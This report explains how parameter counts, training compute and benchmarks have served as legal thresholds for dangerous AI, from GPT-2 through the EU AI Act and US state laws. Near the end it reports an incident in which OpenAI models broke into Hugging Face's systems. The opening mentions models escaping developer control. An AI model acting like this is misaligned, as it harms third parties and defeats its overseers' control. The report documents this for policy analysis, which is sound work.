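# Parameter counts, training compute and benchmark scores as thresholds for dangerous AI: how well they have worked

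## What the thresholds measure and what they are for

A threshold for dangerous AI is a number, fixed in advance, used to decide which AI models get extra scrutiny. Since 2019, companies and governments have mostly based these thresholds on a model's size, the amount of computation used to train it, or its score on a test. The thresholds apply mainly to general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. The fear is that a capable enough model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid, or could escape its developer's control.

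Testing a model is the most direct way to find out whether it can do any of this. But testing requires a finished model, time and skilled people, and some decisions have to be made before the model is finished. While a model is still training, the company has to decide how well to guard it against theft. A government may want warning of an unusually powerful model before its release, and preferably before training starts. So someone has to choose which models to examine before anyone knows what they can do.

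### How developers make a model

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern called the architecture. A model's size is its parameter count. The training data is mostly text, which developers split into tokens (words or pieces of words).

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned a great deal about the world, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says it "does not yet follow instructions".

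Post-training turns that raw predictor into something useful. Meta's team trained it in several rounds on example instructions and on human preferences between answers, and added tool use at the same stage. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good attempts. Developers increasingly get their improvements from post-training, according to an international expert assessment summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

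Running the finished model, called inference, also uses compute. One answer takes very little compared with a training run, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, points out that the total across all users can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. More important for thresholds, a developer can use extra inference compute on a single hard question by having the model reason at length or write many answers and keep the best. This improves the model's performance without changing its parameters or training.

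In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model gains some of the stronger model's ability with much less computation than the stronger model needed.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, is a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. Scores depend somewhat on how testers pose the questions. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, scored 87.3 on MMLU when testers showed it five sample questions first, and 88.6 when they showed it none but had it reason step by step.

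### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps that went into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. (Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. The law journal article compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled.) For an ordinary "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the standard estimate of pretraining compute is

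C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as a token passes forward through the model, so the forward pass costs about 2N. Then comes a backward pass, which traces the prediction error back through the layers. That costs about twice as much, because at each layer the computer does two jobs of roughly the forward pass's size: it hands the error on to the layer before, and it works out how that layer's own parameters should change. So 2N plus 4N, or 6N for every token.

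Llama 3.1 405B makes a good worked example because Meta published both inputs, which few developers do. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's own figure is the same. It is nearly four times the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act and slightly more than a third of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that American rules have used, so in 2024 the model exceeded only the European threshold.

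*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, repeats the Llama calculation in detail and gets 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 6 per cent away from the simple formula's result. Most of what the formula leaves out is attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the text. The compute attention needs grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues showed that it stays small while the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model) exceeds one twelfth of the text length. The European Commission's guidelines for AI providers (2025) give the same condition but with the total parameter count in place of the width. This looks like a mistake, since practically every language model would meet that condition, but it does little harm at current text lengths.

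The formula also shows that a model's parameter count can be a poor guide to its training compute. The first three rows below come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) and the fourth from *UberWeb* (2026), which still calls 6ND the standard approximation.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
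| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Alibaba) | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Gopher and Chinchilla took almost the same compute to train, though Gopher is four times as large. Qwen3-1.7B took more compute than GPT-3, though it has about a hundredth as many parameters. Total parameter count is an even poorer guide to training compute for mixture-of-experts models, because they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. For these models, N in the formula should be the number of parameters active on each token, which can be far below the total.

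Training compute can also be estimated without knowing anything about the model, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that peak they achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak near 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If they averaged 40 per cent of peak (20 to 60 is typical), 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 67 days, within the usual two to four months for a large run. Across 23 estimates where both methods were possible, Erben and colleagues found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is close enough for thresholds a factor of ten apart. The Commission accepts either method if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent.

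Deciding which computation to count is harder. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent, and at most about 14 per cent among the large models they knew of. A year later Erben and colleagues estimated that post-training made up roughly 20 per cent of the training compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The EU's law counts all computation meant to improve the model before release. Under the Commission's guidelines, that includes computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples the developer discards. It does not include the training of a teacher model used in distillation, so a small model can gain ability from a much larger one without the larger model's training compute being added to its total.

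AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, shows how much these choices can change a compute estimate. It learned by playing against itself, and by Erben and colleagues' figures it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it. Applying 6ND to the learning alone would leave out more than 99 per cent of the compute. In reinforcement learning on language models, the model must also write out its attempts before it can learn from them, but nothing public suggests that the proportions are nearly as lopsided.

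### A filter, a trigger or a limit

Choosing a number does not determine what should happen when a model exceeds it, and people who argue about thresholds often have different consequences in mind.

A threshold used as a filter selects models for a closer look. When a model exceeds it, the developer must notify someone, run tests, or both, but exceeding it does not show whether the model is dangerous. Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds should be used this way, and they point to similar filters elsewhere. For instance, the EU's Digital Services Act requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not a particular platform has been found to have done harm.

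A trigger switches on safeguards. If tests show that a model gives a novice real help in making a weapon, the developer must tighten security or block certain uses before going ahead. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give this role to capability thresholds, which describe something the model can do. They argue that capability is a better guide to risk than compute and easier to assess than risk itself.

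A limit is a level that nobody may exceed, and other industries define limits directly in terms of risk. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Koessler and colleagues think risk limits are right in principle, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. For now, they would use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds.

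The distinction matters because the same mistake has different consequences for a filter than for a limit. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on an evaluation, whereas a limit would keep a useful product from being released. A dangerous model that slips under a filter may get no evaluation, and then no later safeguard is triggered. Heim and Koessler sensibly conclude that the cruder the measure, the milder and more reversible its consequences should be.

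The EU's compute threshold works partly as a trigger, because it brings duties to reduce risks and secure the model as well as the duty to evaluate it. To escape these duties, a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. Whether compute is "good enough" therefore depends a good deal on which of these consequences one objects to.

### From compute to capability to risk

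Compute thresholds count arithmetic operations only as a proxy for danger. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error in predicting text), models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. These relationships are real but inexact, so some information is lost at each step.

The link from compute to loss is the tightest. Kaplan and colleagues found that, when developers split their compute well between model size and data, loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute then cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and this pattern held across eight orders of magnitude. But the pattern describes one family of models trained on one kind of data. Better data or algorithms give a lower loss for the same compute, so some researchers prefer "effective compute", a count adjusted for these gains. Developers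 also depart from the best split on purpose. Meta trained its smaller Llama models for much longer than the best split implies, because small models are cheaper to run.

Loss is less informative about what a model can do. It is an average over all sorts of text, so a model could become able to plan a cyberattack with little change in its loss. Abilities can also appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic benchmark, and then performance rose well above chance at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. That may well be right, but it offers regulators little reassurance, because an exploit also either works or fails.

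Post-training weakens this link further. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, rose from 45 to 68 per cent after fine-tuning that used about 2 per cent of the compute of its original training. Heim and Koessler report estimates that enhancements after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They still expect models to keep the same ranking, because they think such techniques improve large models as well as small ones.

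Risk depends on much besides the model. The same skill at finding software vulnerabilities helps both the attackers who exploit them and the maintainers who fix them. Training compute doesn't measure how many people want to do harm, whether the developer's safeguards work, or how quickly hospitals and power companies patch their systems.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each of the three links had a strong correlation of 0.8 and the errors at each link were independent. Compute and risk would then correlate at about 0.5, which would be useful for deciding which models to examine first but a poor basis for judging any one model. The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

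A benchmark score starts at capability, so it avoids the first two losses in the chain. It introduces another, because a model that answers test questions well may not do the job well. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes a warning from the 2026 International AI Safety Report that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk".

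### Four tests of a threshold

The first test of a threshold is how many models with the dangerous capability it misses. The second is how many models without that capability it catches, which are false alarms. Lowering a threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both at once requires a better measure, or a second one alongside the first. The right balance also depends on what the threshold is for, since many false alarms are acceptable in a filter but very few are in a limit.

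The third test is whether the threshold keeps its meaning over time. The law journal article cites research which found that better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a model trained with a fixed amount of compute is more capable each year, which seems to be a reason to lower the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues point out that there are also reasons to raise it, since society may learn to cope with a given capability and a regulator can examine only so many models. Benchmark scores lose their meaning when models reach the top of the scale or the questions turn up in the training data.

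The fourth test is whether people can know the number early and outsiders can check it. Compute does well on timing. Erben and colleagues say a developer has a high-confidence estimate of it a few days to two weeks before pretraining begins, whereas a benchmark score can't be measured until there is a model to evaluate.

Training compute and benchmark scores are both hard to check. Estimating compute with the 6ND formula requires a parameter count and a token count, which companies guard as trade secrets. Estimating it from chip use requires less sensitive information, which a cloud provider's billing records could confirm, but that check is much less useful when the provider is also the developer. Outsiders with access to a model can rerun a benchmark, but they cannot easily rule out that the developer trained the model to do badly on it, or that the version they tested is not the one on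 sale.

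## Parameter counts as the first marker, from 2019

Parameter count was the first of the three markers to be used. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write a page or more of coherent prose. It withheld the full model and released a version less than a tenth as large. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. These harms are milder than the weapons and cyberattacks behind later thresholds, but OpenAI similarly treated a larger model as requiring more caution.

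### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and released them one at a time over nine months. Synced (2019) reported the last release on 5 November.

| Release (2019) | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* why OpenAI released the smaller models first. Larger models tended to write coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI expected them to be more useful to a propagandist, and the smaller ones could serve as a trial. Before the May release, OpenAI also considered how soon others would build something similar and how much demand there was for harmless uses.

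Between stages, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It also gave outside researchers early access to the larger models. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. In their first study, the model continued a real New York Times article, and a person picked the few most readable of every 20 attempts. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66 per cent of the time. They found the two larger models' stories credible around 75 per cent of the time, a rate statistically similar to that for the real articles. A second study replaced the human picker with an automatic filter, which is closer to how a spammer would work, and produced the scores in the table. The last doubling in size added 0.19 points, and OpenAI cited this small gain as a reason to release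 the full model.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it a little further) on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and it then produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. Fine-tuning like this does not change the parameter count. Text from larger versions of GPT-2 was also harder to detect. A simple classifier recognised 88 per cent of the smallest model's unfiltered output but 74 per cent of the largest's, where guessing would get 50. A better detector reached about 95 per cent on the largest model, but OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9 per cent.

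The monitoring detected people discussing misuse but nobody writing code for it. The discussion had declined by May, and Solaiman and colleagues attributed most of what there had been to press coverage of the announcement. They acknowledged that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

Other developers also began to base releases on model size. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that this matched what was already public. Others built similar models despite OpenAI's delay. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

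### What became of models that size

GPT-2 was mostly a false alarm. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director at the time of the release, wrote in *Import AI 375* (2024) that all the predicted misuses did happen, but "mostly happened with significantly better AI systems that came out far later". He thought the most disruptive use so far was producing low-grade web content for money, which OpenAI had not listed. He also suspected that withholding the model had provoked some of the replications, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong.

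No one could have kept models of GPT-2's size out of circulation for long, because they became much cheaper to train. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. In January 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), trained a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 evaluations. The training took three hours and cost about $73.

People involved in GPT-2's release still disagree about whether the caution was a mistake. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company then treated its systems, including GPT-2, with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" because it expected human-level AI to arrive in one jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, disputed this, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He said that none of the caution had rested on expecting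 a jump, that OpenAI had released the model step by step and shared what it learned, and that many security experts had thanked the company.

Brundage seems right about the process. Nobody knew in February 2019 what people would do with GPT-2, and a nine-month delay is a modest, reversible response to a crude warning sign. Oren Etzioni, whose institute staged the release of its own model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The case for a gradual release does not make 1.5 billion parameters a sensible threshold.

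Models with about 1.5 billion parameters have also become much more capable. GPT-2, at that size, sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, while the fine-tuned model that scored 68 per cent on GSM8K's mathematics problems is slightly smaller. Size did rank the four GPT-2 models correctly, as the larger ones wrote text that was more convincing and harder to detect. But those four shared a design and a source of training text, so size was almost the only difference between them.

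### Gopher and Chinchilla

For the next three years, developers mostly varied model size. The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. All three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

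Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested whether this was a good use of compute. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs, they fixed nine compute budgets and tried different model sizes within each. Because a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens to stay within the same budget, the loss at each budget fell as size increased, reached a minimum at the best size for that budget, and then rose.

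This method and two others gave nearly the same result, that model size and data should grow in about equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is and normally shrinks during training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for shrinking it in every run, whatever the run's length, which made shorter runs look worse than they could have been.

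The third of their methods fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. Adding parameters shrinks only the second term. With the fitted constants (A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7, β = 0.28), Gopher's limited size added about 0.05 to its loss and its limited data about 0.25, so more parameters could have improved it only slightly.

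For Gopher's compute budget, the three methods recommended a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters. So the team trained one, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, against Gopher's 280 billion and 300 billion. (The slightly different token counts tabulated earlier come from another paper.)

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 43.9% |
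| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 67.6% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects and lost on four. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) and split text into tokens slightly differently, and the team had only these two runs at full scale. Still, the team had predicted the result from small runs before training Chinchilla, so the optimiser is unlikely to explain most of the gap. A threshold of 100 billion parameters would have covered GPT-3 and Gopher but not Chinchilla, the best model of the three.

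Developers then raised the ratio of training tokens to parameters well above Chinchilla's. Gopher had about one token per parameter and Chinchilla had 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute, which leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Llama 3.1 405B had about 39 tokens per parameter, and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, which is barely larger than GPT-2, had about 21,000.

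### Total and active parameters

Mixture-of-experts models add a second problem, because each has two parameter counts. In an ordinary model, every token passes through the same large block of parameters in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters used for a given token.

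Mixtral 8x7B, an early open model, has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it at 47 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones. The other 34 billion belong to the six unused experts in each layer. Each expert therefore has about 5.7 billion parameters across all the layers, and the parts that every token uses have about 1.7 billion.

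The gap between total and active parameters has since widened. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, a ratio of 27 to 1, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported when the company published the model in July 2026 that its router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but uses fewer for each token.

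A rule could specify either total or active parameters, but neither count ranks models well by ability. Instella-MoE, a small open model, has 16 billion total parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), it had a higher average score than OLMo-3-7B, a dense model with 7 billion parameters, despite having fewer active parameters. But it was only "competitive" with Qwen3.5-4B, which has a quarter as many total parameters.

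The active parameter count determines the computation per token, which is why the 6ND estimate uses it. The total count determines how much memory the model needs, because every expert has to be loaded even if most are idle. Even with heavy compression, at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes. Of two equally capable open models, the smaller is more worrying because more people can run it, whereas OpenAI assumed in 2019 that risk increased with size.

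Developers can also reduce a model's parameter count without reducing its computation per token. *Tying the Loop* (2026) describes doing this by sharing experts between layers, so that the layers reuse the same parameters. The technique is meant to save memory, but it would also get a model under a legal limit on parameters.

### What remains in law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, still uses the parameter count in two places to help classify models. Recital 98, part of the explanatory preamble, concerns whether a model is general-purpose, not whether it is dangerous. It says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts), should be considered to display "significant generality". Providers of general-purpose models have to document them and give information to the companies that build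 on them. The size threshold is low enough that GPT-2 would exceed it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use training compute as the main indicator of generality instead.

Annex XIII links parameter counts more directly to danger. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the Act's compute threshold, and the annex lists what the Commission must consider. The number of parameters comes first, followed by the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and evaluations, and the model's reach among businesses and other users. The annex sets no parameter threshold, which seems about right, and the count can support a case for designation but isn't enough on its own.

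The best argument for keeping parameter count as a marker is that anyone can check it when the developer publishes the weights, the file of trained parameter values. The file contains tables of numbers, and the parameter count is the sum of their sizes. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has a table with 768 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, which makes 38.6 million. Another table, for positions in the text, adds 0.8 million, and twelve layers of 7.1 million each bring the total to 124 million. OpenAI first announced this model as having 117 million parameters and later corrected the figure, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could have found the mistake in minutes.

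An open model's weights file doesn't show how many tokens the developer used for training, so outsiders can't check training compute from the file as they can the parameter count. But a regulator that doubts the compute figure needs only the token count from the developer to make its own 6ND estimate. For a mixture-of-experts model, the accompanying settings show how many experts the router picks, so outsiders can also work out the active parameter count. When a developer keeps its weights private, the parameter count is as hard to verify as the training compute.

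## The training-compute thresholds written into law, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, most lawmakers who set a numerical threshold for dangerous AI chose training compute. Nearly all American measures have used 10²⁶ FLOP, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. The rules differ more in which computation counts towards the threshold, what a developer must do after exceeding it, and who can change it.

| Measure | Threshold (FLOP) | What counts | What exceeding it triggers | Who can change it | Status in December 2026 |
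|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training | Reports to the Commerce Department | Commerce Department | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (2025) | 10²⁶ | Training of models with private weights | Export licence for the weights | Commerce Department | The department rescinded it in May 2025 |
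| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | 10²⁵ | All computation meant to improve the model before release | Notice to the Commission and a presumption of systemic risk | Commission | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Commission guidelines: general-purpose models | 10²³, if the model generates language, images or video | Computation that directly updates parameters | Documentation and copyright duties | Commission | In use, not binding |
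| Commission guidelines: modified models | One third of the original model's compute | The modification | The modifier takes on a provider's duties | Commission | In use, not binding |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ and over $100 million | Training, with a separate test for fine-tuning | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, audits | State agency, from 2027 | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
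| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Original training and later modifications | Transparency and incident reports, and more for large developers | Legislature | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶, and over $100 million before March 2026 | As in California since March 2026 | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reports | Legislature | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | As in California | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reports | Legislature | Enacted |
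| Great American AI Act draft, partly reintroduced as the FRONTIER Act (2026) | 10²⁶ | Much as in California | Transparency reports, with frameworks and audits for large developers | Commerce Department, upwards only | Bill in House committees |

### Where the numbers came from

When President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, the largest known model was OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Google's Gemini Ultra followed in December, at perhaps 5 × 10²⁵. The order's main threshold was about five times GPT-4's compute, and no model on the market had reached it, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

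The EU's negotiators, who agreed on the AI Act that December, set a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which covered the best models of the day. The Commission said then that these included GPT-4 and probably Gemini, and that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough. The American threshold was higher and would cover only the next generation of models. Neither threshold was based on evidence that models become dangerous at a particular amount of compute.

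The drafters intended these thresholds to be provisional. Those in the 2023 US executive order were to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act describes 10²⁵ floating-point operations as an initial threshold, which the Commission should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve.

The academic work behind the thresholds was just as tentative. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards and registration for models that might have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Such capabilities can arise unexpectedly, so a developer can't be sure before training which models will have them. The paper therefore used training compute as a simple, measurable proxy, though an imperfect one that would need updating. The Center for Data Innovation says the legal definitions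 have no strong technical basis, which seems fair. A compute threshold can still be a useful filter if it is roughly right, but there is no good reason to treat 10²⁶ as the point where danger starts.

The European Commission did publish its reasoning for a lower threshold, 10²³, which it uses to identify general-purpose models. It started from the AI Act's use of one billion parameters as a marker of generality. Its guidelines then estimate the training compute of eight unnamed models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates range from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³, and only one is clearly below 10²³. An earlier draft had proposed an even lower threshold, based on a sample that included several smaller training runs. The Commission dropped those models because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. The threshold therefore depended on which models officials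 considered typical.

### The first American rules

Executive Order 14110 used its thresholds to determine which companies had to report to the government. It didn't ban training above them or require a license for it. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests.

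For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, the threshold was 10²³. The order didn't explain why this was a thousand times lower, but biological models have been much smaller than language models, and what they learn is more closely related to designing a pathogen, one of the main feared harms. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ for a different purpose, to classify a model as general-purpose.

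Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The first model known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok 3, came out the following month, so apparently no released model passed the main threshold while the order applied.

In Biden's last week in office, the Commerce Department published its AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule mostly about chips. It would also have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful models to most countries. The licence requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted those whose weights were already public and private models less powerful than the best public one. This threshold affected who could possess a model, a much heavier consequence than having to file a report. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the framework. Neither measure had gone through Congress,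 so a new administration could cancel both on its own.

### Europe's rebuttable presumption

The AI Act defines systemic risk by "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It treats compute as evidence of these capabilities. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them, but the provider may argue that it doesn't.

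The European Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it calculated it. A provider whose estimate is lower must keep counting throughout the model's life, because later training may push the total over the threshold.

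A provider that contests the classification carries the burden of proof. It should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished, along with details such as the architecture and the amount of training data. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, since a model that needs them still poses the risk. The provider's duties continue while it contests the classification and end if the Commission accepts its argument. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

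The standard set by "the most advanced models" rises over time, and the Commission says it does not have a fixed level of capability in mind. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have been hard to exempt when Meta released it in 2024. The case for exempting it would be much easier to make now, though neither the model nor the threshold has changed. Comparing models this way keeps the category small, which helps a regulator with limited staff. But it could also exempt a model that can still help someone make a weapon, just because better models have appeared.

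The European Commission can extend the law's reach by designating an individual model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk, after which the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. It can also change the threshold itself, which is still 10²⁵, through a delegated act (a form of secondary legislation). Its *General FAQ* says the Commission must do so when technological developments make this necessary.

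The duties for models with systemic risk, which include reporting serious incidents, began in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A model that exceeds the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP is probably general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model's actual capabilities decide its classification, whether it is above or below the threshold. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, that is not general-purpose because it only transcribes speech.

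A provider's duties normally begin when it puts a model on the EU market, but Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume a model they use only internally is exempt. Her example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI found that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. Under the guidelines, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. It is unclear whether a pure research model meets either condition.

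### How 10²⁶ spread through the states

In 2024, California's legislature used the order's number in SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Under the bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), fine-tuning a covered model also produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

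The bill adjusted its dollar amounts only for inflation, so cheaper computation would have raised the effective compute threshold without a vote. At the chip speeds in the earlier Llama example, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million hours on a single H100 chip. Once an hour cost less than about $1.44, a model could exceed 10²⁶ operations and still fall outside the bill. A state agency was to set a new compute threshold from January 2027, but the old one would have stayed if the agency failed to do so.

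SB 1047 would have placed heavier duties on developers of models above 10²⁶ operations than any other measure of the period. Before training, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, strong cybersecurity and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it singled out models by cost and size.

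A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold but required much less of developers that exceed it. They must publish a basic report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Only those that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a safety framework.

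SB 53 also lost much of its flexibility in the legislature. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists, among other changes, the exclusion of all models below the compute threshold and the removal of the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. The committee attributes the narrowing to critics' opposition.

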